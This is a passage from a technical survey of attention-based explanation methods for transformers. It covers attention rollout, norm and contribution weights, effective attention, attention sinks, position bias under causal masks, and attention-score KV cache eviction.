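Rollout's deletion score was 0.211, compared with 0.432 to 0.525 for the other three pairs. It had the best score in eight of the nine classes. Each of these figures mixes the quality of an explanation with the behaviour of a particular network, though. Comparisons within the transformer are more informative:

| Method, applied to the vision transformer | Wafer maps | MVTec photographs |
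|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.211 | 0.770 |
| CLS attention in the last layer only | 0.367 | 0.857 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | – |
| Random order | 0.480 | – |
| RISE | 0.093 | 0.656 |

Rollout beats last-layer attention on both datasets, which is direct evidence that following attention through the layers adds something. On the wafer maps it is also far better than Grad-CAM, which does no better than chance on this model. RISE wins on both. It hides random parts of the image 4,000 times and records the model's confidence each time, so it needs no assumptions about attention, but it costs 4,000 runs of the model instead of one. (The RISE and random scores for wafers come from one of three training runs, on which rollout scored 0.221.)

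The scores depend heavily on how the pixels are removed. The wafer scores above come from setting pixels to zero, the value of the empty background. When Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead, rollout's score rose from 0.221 to 0.693, and it lost its lead over the other three pairs. They suggest that blurring a compact cluster of faulty chips leaves enough of it for the model to recognise. That is plausible for this dataset, but it also means that rollout's score with zeroed pixels partly reflects the removal method.

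The second dataset, MVTec AD, contains photographs of objects such as carpets and transistors. On this dataset, rollout had the worst deletion score of the four pairs, so its heatmaps were the least faithful. But they looked the most convincing, because they overlapped most with the defects that people had marked. They scored 0.244 for overlap, compared with 0.102 to 0.141 for Grad-CAM on the other networks. This test used a single training run and a transformer already trained on other photographs, and Jia and colleagues can't say which of several differences from the wafer study explains the reversal.

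Results on ordinary photographs are less favourable. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, ran 13 methods on 1,000 images with a standard vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Rollout was the most stable. Adding slight noise to an image changed its heatmap about half as much as it changed the next most stable method's. But the heatmap's highest point fell inside the box around the object in only 64% of images, compared with 61% for a random point and 93% for Grad-CAM.

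Nishankar and colleagues describe the rollout maps as nearly flat, which would explain both results, since a map that barely depends on the image is bound to be stable. One would also expect flat maps if the rows of the rollout matrix grow more alike over 12 layers. Rollout also scored lowest on one of their measures of faithfulness, but they consider that measure inconclusive.

Rollout also does worse than other methods in removal tests. In *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026), researchers removed patches from both ends of each method's ranking and scored the method by the difference between the two curves, where higher is better. On the ImageNet photo collection, rollout scored 0.27, while three methods that use more than attention weights scored 0.34 to 0.38. The gap was wider on a two-class test with another collection, where rollout scored 0.15 and the other three scored 0.40 to 0.46.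 The paper's own method scored highest in both tests, but rollout also trailed the two established methods.

Rollout did somewhat better in *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which covers models that answer questions about images. On questions from one benchmark that the model had answered correctly, rollout ranked between third and sixth of eight methods, depending on the measure.

Rollout is weak at least partly because it ignores the class. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, includes gradient attention rollout, a variant with gradients in the product. The version that used the gradient of the class in question did better than the version that didn't. It was also one of the two strongest methods in the deletion tests, although whether it ranked above Grad-CAM depended on how the researchers replaced the missing patches.

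Rollout doesn't apply to many models. Nishankar and colleagues could compute it for only one of their seven vision transformers. The other six have no class token, so no row of the matrix belongs to the output, and most of them restrict or replace attention between distant patches. Language models that generate text have an output position, but their causal mask biases both rollout and flow towards the earliest tokens.

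### Models that learn their residual weights

In a standard transformer, the old hidden state enters the new one with a coefficient of 1. An identity matrix is therefore the right way for rollout to represent this contribution, even if 0.5 is the wrong weight for it. Some recent models do not fix this coefficient.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, drop it because adding up all the layers' outputs with equal weight makes hidden states grow with depth and dilutes each layer's contribution. In the notation of Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, their learned sum is

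$$h_{l+1}=\sum_{i\le l}\beta_{i\to l}\,h_i,\qquad \sum_{i\le l}\beta_{i\to l}=1,$$

where the model computes the weights $\beta$ (written $\alpha$ in the original) from the content of the states. This isn't a rare experiment. Kimi (2026) built Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on this design.

A constant multiple of the identity matrix cannot represent such a sum, because the share that comes from the previous state differs between layers and between inputs, and may be close to zero. The graph also changes, since a layer near the top can draw directly on the input vectors, whereas every route in rollout's product passes through every layer in turn.

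One could add these shortcuts to the graph and weight them by the learned $\beta$, which the model already computes. Javadov's study of a 0.6-billion-parameter model that learns such weights between blocks of layers gives a reason to doubt this approach. He used 200 prompts that list key-value pairs and ask for the value of one key. He removed one source at a time, rescaled the remaining weights and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell.

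At the feed-forward steps, the current block had 60% of the weight, and removing it worsened performance by 1.25. The input vectors had only 23%, but removing them worsened performance by 6.38. The most recently completed block had about 9%, and removing it made almost no difference. These results come from one small model on an artificial task, but they suggest that replacing 0.5 with the model's own residual weights would repeat the original mistake of treating a weight as the size of a contribution.

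DeepSeek's models depart from the standard design in a milder way. They keep several parallel copies of the hidden state at each position. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the update is

$$X_{l+1}=B_l X_l+C_l\,F_l(A_l X_l),$$

where $X_l$ holds the copies, $F_l$ is the layer, and $A_l$, $B_l$ and $C_l$ are learned (this $A_l$ has nothing to do with attention weights). $B_l$ takes the place of the identity matrix. *mHC* (2025), which introduced this version, reports that leaving $B_l$ unconstrained made training unstable, so DeepSeek forces its rows and columns to add up to 1.

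Because of that constraint, the sum of the copies still passes through each layer unchanged, and mixing the copies moves nothing between positions. To that extent, the idea behind rollout's identity term still holds. But each layer takes its own weighted blend of the copies as input and writes its output back with further learned weights. The proportion of old to new content in the next layer's input depends on all three matrices, so a fixed split between attention and the residual connection is even less justified than in BERT.

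## Why an attention weight is not the size of a contribution

Rollout and flow change which token gets credit for an attention weight. But like summed attention, they assume that a weight measures how much one position takes from another, and that weights from different heads and layers are comparable. Both assumptions are weak, even where each position still contains information only from its own token.

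### A large weight on a short vector

Let $u_j$ be the value vector at position $j$ after multiplication by the head's output matrix. The head then adds

$$o_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,u_j$$

to the hidden state at position $i$. Position $j$ supplies $\alpha_{ij}u_j$, so the weight is only one of two factors. Suppose a head gives SEP a weight of 0.9 and "key" a weight of 0.1, but the vector for SEP has length 0.2 and the vector for "key" has length 3. SEP then adds a vector of length 0.18, and "key" adds one of length 0.30.

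Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore proposed norm-based analysis, which measures the length of $\alpha_{ij}u_j$ instead of the weight alone. The two measures would give the same ranking if all the vectors $u_j$ in a head were equally long, but in BERT their lengths vary. Over 992 Wikipedia passages, the standard deviation of the lengths within a head averaged 22% of their mean. In the most variable head, in layer 2, lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so two positions with equal weights could add vectors that differ in length by a factor of 13.

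For some tokens the error is systematic, whereas a random spread of 22% would mostly add noise to a ranking. The rank correlation between a position's weight and the length of its vector was −0.69 for SEP, −0.34 for CLS and −0.25 for full stops and commas, compared with −0.06 for all other tokens. So BERT's heads tend to give SEP the most weight where its vector is shortest. When Kobayashi and colleagues plotted lengths instead of weights, the contributions of special tokens and punctuation were generally small.

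Words that were rarer in BERT's training text also tended to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but a word's frequency had almost no relation to its attention weight (0.06). Common words like "the" apparently contribute less because their vectors are shorter, not because their weights are lower, so a sum of weights leaves out most of this difference.

### Why BERT attends to a separator

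SEP tokens receive heavy attention in BERT's middle layers but gather little from the words around them, because heads at the SEP positions put more than 90% of their attention on the SEP tokens themselves. This counts against one of the two explanations Clark and colleagues considered for the heavy attention, that the SEP positions collect information about a whole segment for other heads to read.

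Clark and colleagues preferred the explanation that attention to SEP is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its usual task doesn't apply. In the head that links direct objects to their verbs, for example, words other than nouns mostly attend to SEP. They also computed how fast BERT's training loss would change if each attention weight changed slightly. Attention to SEP becomes high in layer 5, and from that layer on, the gradients for attention to SEP become very small.

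Short vectors explain how a head can do nothing even though its weights must add up to 1. By the triangle inequality, which *One Token Is Enough* (2026) applies to the same question in diffusion language models,

$$\lVert o_i\rVert\le\sum_j\alpha_{ij}\lVert u_j\rVert .$$

If nearly all the weight falls on short vectors, the head's output must be short too. The residual connection then carries the old hidden state forward almost unchanged.

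This leaves open what the SEP positions contain. Pascual and colleagues concluded that BERT stores general context there. Both accounts may be right about different heads, because one head's matrices can shrink the information in a hidden state to almost nothing while another's preserve it. Summed attention includes the full weight on SEP in either case, so it cannot distinguish between them.

### Vectors that cancel

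Length alone still overstates some contributions. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel, so together they have little effect on the sum. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone account for this by measuring how far each vector moves the output along the output's final direction.

Their measure follows from the formula for the output. Taking the dot product of both sides with $o_i$ and dividing by $\lVert o_i\rVert^2$ gives

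$$1=\sum_j\frac{o_i\cdot\alpha_{ij}u_j}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2}.$$

Each term in the sum is the contribution weight of one position. Writing the dot product as two lengths times a cosine splits it into three factors:

$$c_{ij}=\alpha_{ij}\times\frac{\lVert u_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\times\cos(o_i,u_j).$$

A contribution weight is the product of the attention weight, the length of the vector relative to the output, and how closely the two agree in direction. It is negative if the vector points against the output. Mickus and colleagues used the same kind of projection to split BERT's final hidden states into parts.

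In this example, a head with two-dimensional vectors reads from three tokens:

| Token | Attention weight | Vector $u_j$ | Length of weighted vector | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | (2, 0) | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.25 | (−2, 0) | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| C | 0.25 | (0, 4) | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The output is (0.5, 1). A has twice the attention weight of C, and their weighted vectors have the same length. But B cancels half of A's contribution, so C's net contribution to the output is twice A's.

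Direction matters a great deal in practice. Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested how well the separate factors predict contribution weights in Llama-3.1-8B. Outside the first position of each text, attention weights alone accounted for 45% of the variance. Multiplying them by relative length raised this to 58%, and multiplying them by the cosine instead raised it to 83%. At the first position, attention weights alone accounted for only 8%.

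The first token received 71% of the attention in the model but made 14% of the contribution. The paper lists the same figures for the 3B version of Llama, which may be a copying error. Including direction doesn't always lower the first token's share. In the 1B version, it raised the share from 15%, measured by attention times length, to 24%, measured by contribution weight.

Removing a token can also change the output even if its contribution weight is zero, because the weight describes how the sum came about rather than what would happen if part of it were missing. If one token adds (1, 0) and another adds (−1, 1), the output is (0, 1) and the first token's contribution weight is zero. Without that token, the output would be (−1, 1).

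### Removal tests on four language models

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested whether these corrections help to find the positions a model depends on. They used Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, and compared four scores:

- the attention weight
- the weight times the length of the vector
- that product divided by the length of the layer's attention output
- the contribution weight, ignoring its sign

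They averaged each position's score over the later positions that read from it. Then, in every layer, they set the vectors with the highest or lowest scores to zero and measured the change in perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. This changes the vectors inside the model, so it tests the premises about size without assuming that a position still represents its token.

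On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, contribution weights did best in all four models at every removal rate, and raw attention did worst. Including direction brought the largest improvement. The overall pattern was similar on educational web pages. Llama-3.1-8B was also tested on standard benchmarks, including general-knowledge questions, after the lowest-scoring vectors were removed. Its accuracy held up at higher removal rates when vectors were scored by contribution weight.

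In their main tests, Cunningham and Muça Cirone did not remove attention sinks, which are positions, often the first, that receive much attention but add little to the output. They excluded sinks because they carry no meaning of their own, and identified them by a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the marker that begins a text. When they allowed sinks to be removed, taking out the positions with the most attention made the models collapse immediately, while taking out those with the highest contribution weights did more gradual damage.

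The paper counts this collapse against attention. But it measures the effect of removing top-ranked tokens by comprehensiveness, where a large loss of performance is a *good* score. The exclusion is reasonable if the question is which words influenced an answer. Raw attention was better at identifying what the model depends on, because it gave higher ranks than contribution weights did to positions that the model could not do without.

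Qwen3-8B relies on several attention sinks, and most of the scores ranked some of them as unimportant. When the sinks were not protected, removing the lowest-scoring positions damaged the model early. A position can therefore be essential even though it adds little, so correcting an attention weight for vector length and direction gives a better estimate of the contribution's size but still doesn't measure the position's importance.

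### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about whether attention weights explained predictions before they looked closely at vector lengths. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace reported that the weights in trained text classifiers correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving a word out. They also searched for alternative weights for each text and often found very different ones that barely changed the prediction. They concluded that the original weights could not faithfully explain the predictions.

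In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) directly changed the attention weights in trained classifiers. Higher weights sometimes had larger effects on the output, but gradient-based rankings often predicted those effects better. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's weak correlations but objected to their search for alternative attention weights. A trained part of the model computes the original weights, whereas Jain and Wallace had made up new weights for one text at a time without showing that any model would produce them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention, the resulting weights were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's.

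They also tested whether the weights were useful outside the model that produced them, by giving them to a simple classifier that processes each word in isolation. In predicting diabetes from hospital notes, the classifier scored 0.75 with the original weights, 0.50 with the deliberately different ones and 0.40 with equal weights, where 1 is perfect. On film reviews, the original weights also scored higher than the different ones, at 0.91 and 0.70. In predicting the type of anaemia, however, both sets scored 0.93. The original weights seem to carry information about which words matter, although not in every task.

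Some of the datasets could not test whether attention explains a model's predictions, because the model did not need learned attention weights to do well on them. On news articles, Wiegreffe and Pinter found that replacing the learned weights with equal ones lowered the score only from 0.964 to 0.960.

Most of this evidence comes from recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top. The dispute was therefore about whether one weight measures importance, and didn't address whether weights can be added across heads and layers. Even in these networks, the weight on a position didn't measure the importance of the word there alone, because the recurrent network had already mixed in information from neighbouring words.

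### Why many sets of weights give the same output

Brunner and colleagues proved that alternative weights exist for transformers too, provided the text is long enough. Stack the vectors $u_j$ of an $n$-token text as the rows of a matrix $T$. A row of attention weights $a$ then produces the output $aT$. Each value vector in BERT has 64 numbers, so the rank of $T$ is at most 64. If $n$ is larger than 64, there are non-zero rows $\tilde a$ with $\tilde aT=0$, and

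$$(a+\tilde a)\,T=aT .$$

The new weights must also be possible outputs of a softmax, so they must be positive and add up to 1. For the total to stay at 1, the entries of $\tilde a$ must add up to zero. This adds one equation, so non-zero solutions are certain to exist once $n$ is larger than 65. The original weights are all positive, so multiplying $\tilde a$ by a small enough number keeps the new ones positive. In a text of 128 tokens, the weights at each reading position can therefore change in at least 63 independent directions without changing the head's output.

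Different attention weights can give the same output. For example, if a head's value vectors for three tokens are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 2, although the middle token has three times as much weight in the first set.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, found a gap in this argument. A head computes its weights from queries and keys, which also have 64 numbers each in the models they studied, so the table of scores that goes into the softmax has a rank of at most 64. Brunner and colleagues did not check whether their alternative weights could come from such a table.

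To test this, Bhardwaj and colleagues took film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each. Every set would have needed a table of higher rank than the head could produce. They drew the alternatives at random, so there might still be special sets that a head could produce. They conclude that attention weights are closer to unique than the earlier proof suggested, but not guaranteed to be so.

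They also built models with longer value vectors, which kept the weights unique for texts of up to about 380 tokens. Accuracy on ten text classification datasets did not drop. These were small, one-layer models, though, and even unique weights would not measure the size of each token's contribution, because the vectors they multiply could still differ in length and direction.

The simplest reply to the proof is that the model used one particular set of weights, even if another set would give the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter made this point about the earlier search, arguing that attention can provide *an* explanation without providing the only possible one. The weights the model used matter for attribution because attribution is about how the output changes when a token changes, and two sets of weights with the same output can respond differently to that change. In the three-token example,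 setting the middle vector to zero lowers the output by 1.2 with the first set of weights but by only 0.4 with the second.

The lack of uniqueness is a weaker objection to summed attention than the differences in vector length. Even if a model could have shifted a lot of attention without changing its output, the weights it actually used may still matter to what each token contributed.

### Effective attention

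Brunner and colleagues suggested removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. They split each row of weights into a component that $T$ maps to zero and a component at right angles to it. The second component, which they call effective attention, gives exactly the same output as the original weights.

In BERT, effective attention was identical to raw attention for texts of fewer than 64 tokens. For longer texts, the correlation between the two fell as length increased. Effective attention also lacked the peak in attention to SEP that raw attention had in the middle layers, which fits the idea that attention to SEP in those layers does nothing.

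Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, checked this on five language tasks, using an image classifier to sort BERT's attention tables by visual pattern. On one inference task, 43% of the raw attention tables had vertical stripes, which mostly come from many positions attending to the same separator, compared with 14% of the effective attention tables. With effective attention, SEP and punctuation became less prominent on most tasks, but CLS did not. Kobayashi and colleagues had found small contributions from CLS as well, so the two corrections give different results for one of the tokens that receive the most attention.

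They can disagree because effective attention doesn't measure how much a position adds. In a long text, a position's effective weight is the dot product of its vector $u_j$ with another vector that is the same for all positions. Short vectors therefore tend to get small weights. But in a text of 60 tokens, there is normally nothing to subtract, and SEP keeps its full weight however short its vector is. The correction depends on the length of the text in a way that the head's actual output does not. It is also slower, because it requires a matrix decomposition for each of BERT's 144 heads.

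Effective weights can be negative or larger than 1. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, wanted weights that people could read as proportions, so they changed the projection to keep each row's total at 1 and called the result efficient attention. Their proof that these weights are never negative is wrong. For the vectors 1, 2 and 3 and the attention weights (0.02, 0.02, 0.96), their method gives about (−0.14, 0.33, 0.80).

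Their experiments do support the view that attention helps produce predictions. Replacing one input's efficient attention with another's changed the model's output, while alternative weights that gave the same prediction had the same efficient attention. But this evidence concerns whole rows of weights, and the projection loses information about single tokens. In the earlier three-token example, the projection turns both sets of weights into (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), although removing the middle token would have three times as large an effect with one set as with the other.

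### Heads and layers have no common scale

Even if each weight measured a token's share of what a head writes, adding weights across heads would make sense only if the heads wrote similar amounts. The softmax makes each head's weights sum to 1 at each reading position, however little the head writes. A head that adds a vector of length 0.1 to the hidden state therefore has the same influence on the sum as one that adds a vector of length 10.

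Contribution weights correct for this within a layer. Cunningham and Muça Cirone compare each vector with the combined output of all the layer's heads, so the weights add up to 1 across all heads and positions, and a head that adds little to the output gets a small share. The problem remains across layers, because the weights add up to 1 in every layer, however much that layer's attention changes the hidden state. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked the vectors from all layers together to choose which to remove, results became more erratic in Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, and the lead of contribution weights over raw attention narrowed.

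Ben Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, studied how much different layers depend on attention. In 32-layer language models, they replaced the hidden states of all earlier positions at a chosen layer with noise, leaving the current position's state unchanged. The noise was either random vectors or the original states with their numbers shuffled. In a gentler version, they froze the earlier positions, so that all higher layers read the same old states.

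When three models named the capitals of countries, noise in roughly the top 30% of layers did no harm, and neither did freezing the top half. Ben Artzy and Schwartz also replaced the states for "Italy" in a question about its capital with those for "France". Doing this in the lower layers changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", but doing it in the top third had no effect, so by then the models no longer needed the country's name from its original position.

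Summed attention gives each of those upper layers the same total weight as any other layer. For a question about capitals, nearly a third of the score could come from layers where the content of the earlier positions hardly matters.

Leaving out the upper layers would not solve the problem in general, because other tasks depend on them more. In arithmetic problems, noise was harmless only in about the top 10% of layers, and skipping the attention step in the upper layers reduced accuracy to chance. In a reading test, Llama-2-7B tolerated noise from about layer 25 onward, but Mistral-7B and Yi-6B never fully matched their normal scores. Noise also clearly worsened the news summaries of two of the three models. Freezing generally did less damage than noise, which suggests that the upper layers often still use earlier positions, even when those positions no longer need updating.

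Averages over heads and layers can also look the same when a model behaves differently. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compares cases where a language model obeyed an instruction not to use a word with cases where it used the word anyway. Where failures were most common, the average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both groups. Attention to the forbidden word was 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it failed. Averaging could have hidden a difference in one or two heads, but summing would hide it too.

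### Attention has no sign

An attention weight can't be negative, so a high summed score doesn't show whether a token supported the prediction or counted against it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often a high-scoring input counts against the prediction. They removed the token or image region with the largest score and checked whether the model became less confident in its prediction, as it should if a positive score means support. They averaged the results over three removal methods.

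The table gives the percentage of cases in which the effect was in the wrong direction, for Yelp (restaurant and business reviews), AgNews (news topics) and VQA 2.0 (questions about images).

| Score | Yelp | AgNews | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |

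In one Yelp review that the model classified as negative, raw attention gave positive scores to both "good service" and "horrible garbage". Multiplying attention by the length of the value vector can't give either phrase a negative score, because attention weights and lengths are never negative. Liu and colleagues found that this score did about as badly as raw attention.

The missing sign is only part of the problem. Multiplying attention by the size of the gradient cut the error rate on AgNews from 28% to 7%, even though every score stayed positive. The improvement must have come from picking different words, so many of the words with the most attention had been poor choices.

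The text figures come from recurrent and convolutional networks with one attention layer, so they don't measure the error from summing attention over a transformer's layers and heads. For the image questions, Liu and colleagues also tested two transformers, using the last layer's attention. Scores that combined attention with gradients were wrong more often in the transformers than in the simpler models.

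Negative contribution weights don't solve this problem, because a negative weight means only that a vector points against the combined output of attention in one layer. If that output lowers the probability of the predicted class, a vector that opposes it supports the prediction.

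## Summed attention in left-to-right models

In a left-to-right model, early positions tend to get high attention scores regardless of which words they hold. The causal mask lets more positions attend to them, the first position usually becomes an attention sink, and attention rollout shifts credit towards the first token at every layer. The first two effects distort a ranking of words even within a single layer, where mixing between layers is not a factor.

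### Early positions have more readers

Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over four tokens. Position 1 can read only itself, position 2 gives half of its attention to each of two positions, and so on:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\1/2&1/2&0&0\\1/3&1/3&1/3&0\\1/4&1/4&1/4&1/4\end{pmatrix}$$

The columns add up to 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25. The first token scores more than eight times as high as the last, although the head weights all available tokens equally. All four positions can attend to token 1, while only position 4 can attend to token 4. The extra weights on token 1 are also large, because early positions divide their attention among few tokens.

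Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AhaKV*, proved that this is a general trend. They assume that the numbers in the queries and keys are independent and random, with mean 0 and variance 1. All the weights in a row then have the same expected value, which must be $1/i$ in row $i$ because they add up to 1. Every position that can read $j+1$ can also read $j$, and $j$ has one further reader, itself. The expected difference between the scores of neighbouring positions is therefore

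$$E[S_j-S_{j+1}]=E[\alpha_{jj}]=\frac1j,$$

which is always positive. In a text of 3,600 tokens, the expected scores would be about 8.8 for the first token, 0.69 for the 1,800th and 0.0003 for the last.

The decline in summed attention with position still appears in trained models, although their keys aren't random and their position encodings often work against it by favouring nearby tokens. Gu and colleagues scored the tokens of a 3,600-token text by accumulated attention in one head of LLaMA-2, and the scores fell with position. Keeping only the top-scoring tokens would have discarded most tokens after position 1,500.

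Their remedy is to add up attention only from the last few reading positions. Every earlier token is then read by the same positions, each of which divides its attention among all of them. *When Does Value-Aware KV Eviction Help?* (2026) describes another correction, which divides each score by the number of positions that can read the token. In the four-token example, this gives 0.52, 0.36, 0.29 and 0.25. Some of the slope remains because the division doesn't correct for the large weights that early positions give. To correct for both effects, one could multiply each weight by the number of tokens its reading position can attend to, then average over the positions that can read the token. Uniform attention would then give every token a score of 1.

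### Attention sinks

An attention sink, such as the first token in Llama-3.1-8B, receives far more attention than its contribution to the output would suggest. The number of tokens that can attend to it can't explain this gap. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, separated the two effects by counting only attention from the second half of each text, where every token can attend to many earlier ones. They ran the smallest GPT-2 on 300 texts, each cut to 40 tokens. In layers 4 to 11, position 1 received 56% of this attention on average, compared with about 3% if attention were uniform.

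The usual explanation for sinks is the softmax. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) attributes this explanation to Xiao and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that a head must put its attention somewhere even when no key matches its query well. The first position is convenient because every later position can read it. If its value vector is short, attending to it would add little to the head's output, as with SEP in BERT. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that certain tasks require sinks in softmax models.

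Ran-Milo and colleagues also worked out how GPT-2 produces its sink. Each of its queries includes a learned constant vector, the query bias. The feed-forward network in the first layer turns the position vector of position 1 into a vector with three extremely large numbers. The key matrices of later layers turn those numbers into a key that closely matches the query bias. Every later position therefore has a high attention score for position 1, whatever words either position holds. To confirm this, they changed one component at a time:

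| Change to the model | Average attention to position 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Erase the first token's embedding | 0.561 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Remove the query bias | 0.251 |
| Skip all feed-forward networks | 0.283 |
| Zero the key weights for the three large numbers | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights for three random numbers | 0.563 |

Erasing the first token changes almost nothing, so its high score in GPT-2 is not evidence that the word matters.

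In the third row, changing the position vector left the causal mask as it was, yet attention to position 1 fell below the uniform level. This counts against a rival explanation in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026), which describes sinks as a result of the mask's geometry, present before any training. A causal mask isn't necessary for sinks either, since they also appear in diffusion language models, which read in both directions. The sinks in those models move during generation, and masking them does little harm. The mask may still explain why left-to-right models usually develop their sink at the first position.

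Many other models have no query bias, so they must produce sinks in other ways. Earlier studies also found sinks in models without feed-forward networks or without position encodings. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token jumps at around layer 2, where the norm of the hidden state at that position also rises sharply. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise traces the extreme values in hidden states to a single layer.

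However, the timing doesn't always fit a simple trigger. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) defines a sink as formed when at least half the heads in a layer give position 1 more than 30% of their attention. In Qwen3, the sink formed at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for 40, but the extreme values appeared at layer 6 in both groups. In the models where the timing varied between prompts, the hidden states changed in how evenly their variation was spread over different directions, two to three layers before the sink formed. Editing this spread affected later sinks, weakening them in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but strengthening them in GPT-OSS.

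A ranking of words by attention can leave out the first position, but rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1 can distort the ranking. A head that puts 95% of its attention on a sink is probably doing little at that moment, and its other weights add up to only 0.05. Rescaling would give those weights as much influence on the total as the weights of a head that puts no attention on the sink. Removing the first position also isn't always enough, since models such as Qwen3-8B have several sinks.

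### Rollout's drift to the first token

The causal mask creates another problem for attention rollout. Position 1 can attend only to itself, so any credit that rollout traces back to it in one layer stays there through all the layers below.

Take uniform attention again, with rollout's usual one-half share for the residual connection. Position 2 keeps its own half and gets back half of what it reads, so it keeps 0.75 of itself per layer. After 12 layers,

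$$0.75^{12}\approx 0.03,$$

and rollout assigns the other 97% of the state at position 2 to token 1. Later positions take longer to lose their credit, but the drift is still strong. At position 100, the first token's share is about 57% after 12 layers and more than 99% after 32.

Attention sinks make rollout shift credit to the first position faster. If every position gave 56% of its attention to position 1, as in GPT-2, rollout would move 28% of the remaining credit there at each layer. After eight such layers, all the other tokens together would have about 7% of the credit.

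Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow only on models without a causal mask, and warned that both would favour the first tokens in a left-to-right model. They advised normalising by the number of tokens each position can attend to, but gave no formula. Rescaling the weights within each row can't remove this bias, because position 1's only weight has to remain 1. One could instead divide the final rollout scores by those that uniform attention would produce.

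Several proofs describe the drift in more detail. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* has an exact formula for long texts with uniform attention and no residual connection. If a token stands a fraction $x$ of the way through the text, its influence on the last position after $H$ layers, relative to the average token, is

$$\rho_H(x)=\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac1x\right)^{H-1}.$$

With uniform attention, every token has the same influence after one layer. After two layers, a token 1% of the way through the sequence has 4.6 times the average influence, and a token halfway through has 0.69 times the average. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that early tokens can also gain influence when attention isn't uniform. In a model with only causal attention, the content of every position converges exponentially towards the first token as layers are added.

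Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, added the residual connection. Let $\lambda_t$ be the share of a new state that comes from attention in layer $t$, so that rollout uses the matrix $(1-\lambda_t)I+\lambda_tA^{(t)}$. They prove that, with unlimited depth, all credit ends up at the first token if

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\lambda_t=\infty,$$

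and that it doesn't if the sum is finite. (The proof requires bounds on the model's matrices, which keep every permitted attention weight above some minimum.) With a fixed share of one half, the sum is infinite. Adding the residual connection in the usual way therefore slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it.

In trained models, however, Herasimchyk and colleagues found that early and recent tokens typically had more influence than those in the middle, as measured by gradients and blank-out. They explain this pattern with a theory in which the mask shifts influence towards early tokens, while a stronger residual connection and position encodings that favour nearby tokens shift it towards recent ones.

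They then estimated $\lambda_t$ for each layer from the model's own hidden states. For models with rotary position encodings, they also accounted for the value and output matrices. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance between rollout's profile and the measured one fell from 0.62 without a residual connection to 0.09 with the estimated $\lambda_t$. The distance was also about 85% lower than with a fixed one-half share. The strong drift therefore comes mostly from rollout's assumptions. Because the profiles are averages over many texts, the close match shows that the corrected method captures the general effect of position, but not that it finds the words that mattered in a particular text.

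### Dropping stored keys and values

One common use of accumulated attention doesn't depend on matching positions to words. Because of the causal mask, each head's key and value vectors at a position never change once computed, so the model stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for every new token. The cache grows with the text. Gu and colleagues put it at 128 GB for LLaMA-2-7B with eight texts of 32,000 tokens each, far more memory than the model itself needs.

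Cache eviction saves memory by permanently dropping some of these entries. The best-known score for choosing them comes from H2O, a method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2023. In each layer $l$ and head $h$, it adds up the attention that an entry has received so far:

$$s_j^{l,h}=\sum_{i=j}^{n}\alpha_{ij}^{l,h}.$$

According to *Adaptive Filtering of the KV Cache* (2026), H2O keeps the highest-scoring entries in each layer and head. It also keeps the most recent entries, which few later tokens have attended to so far.

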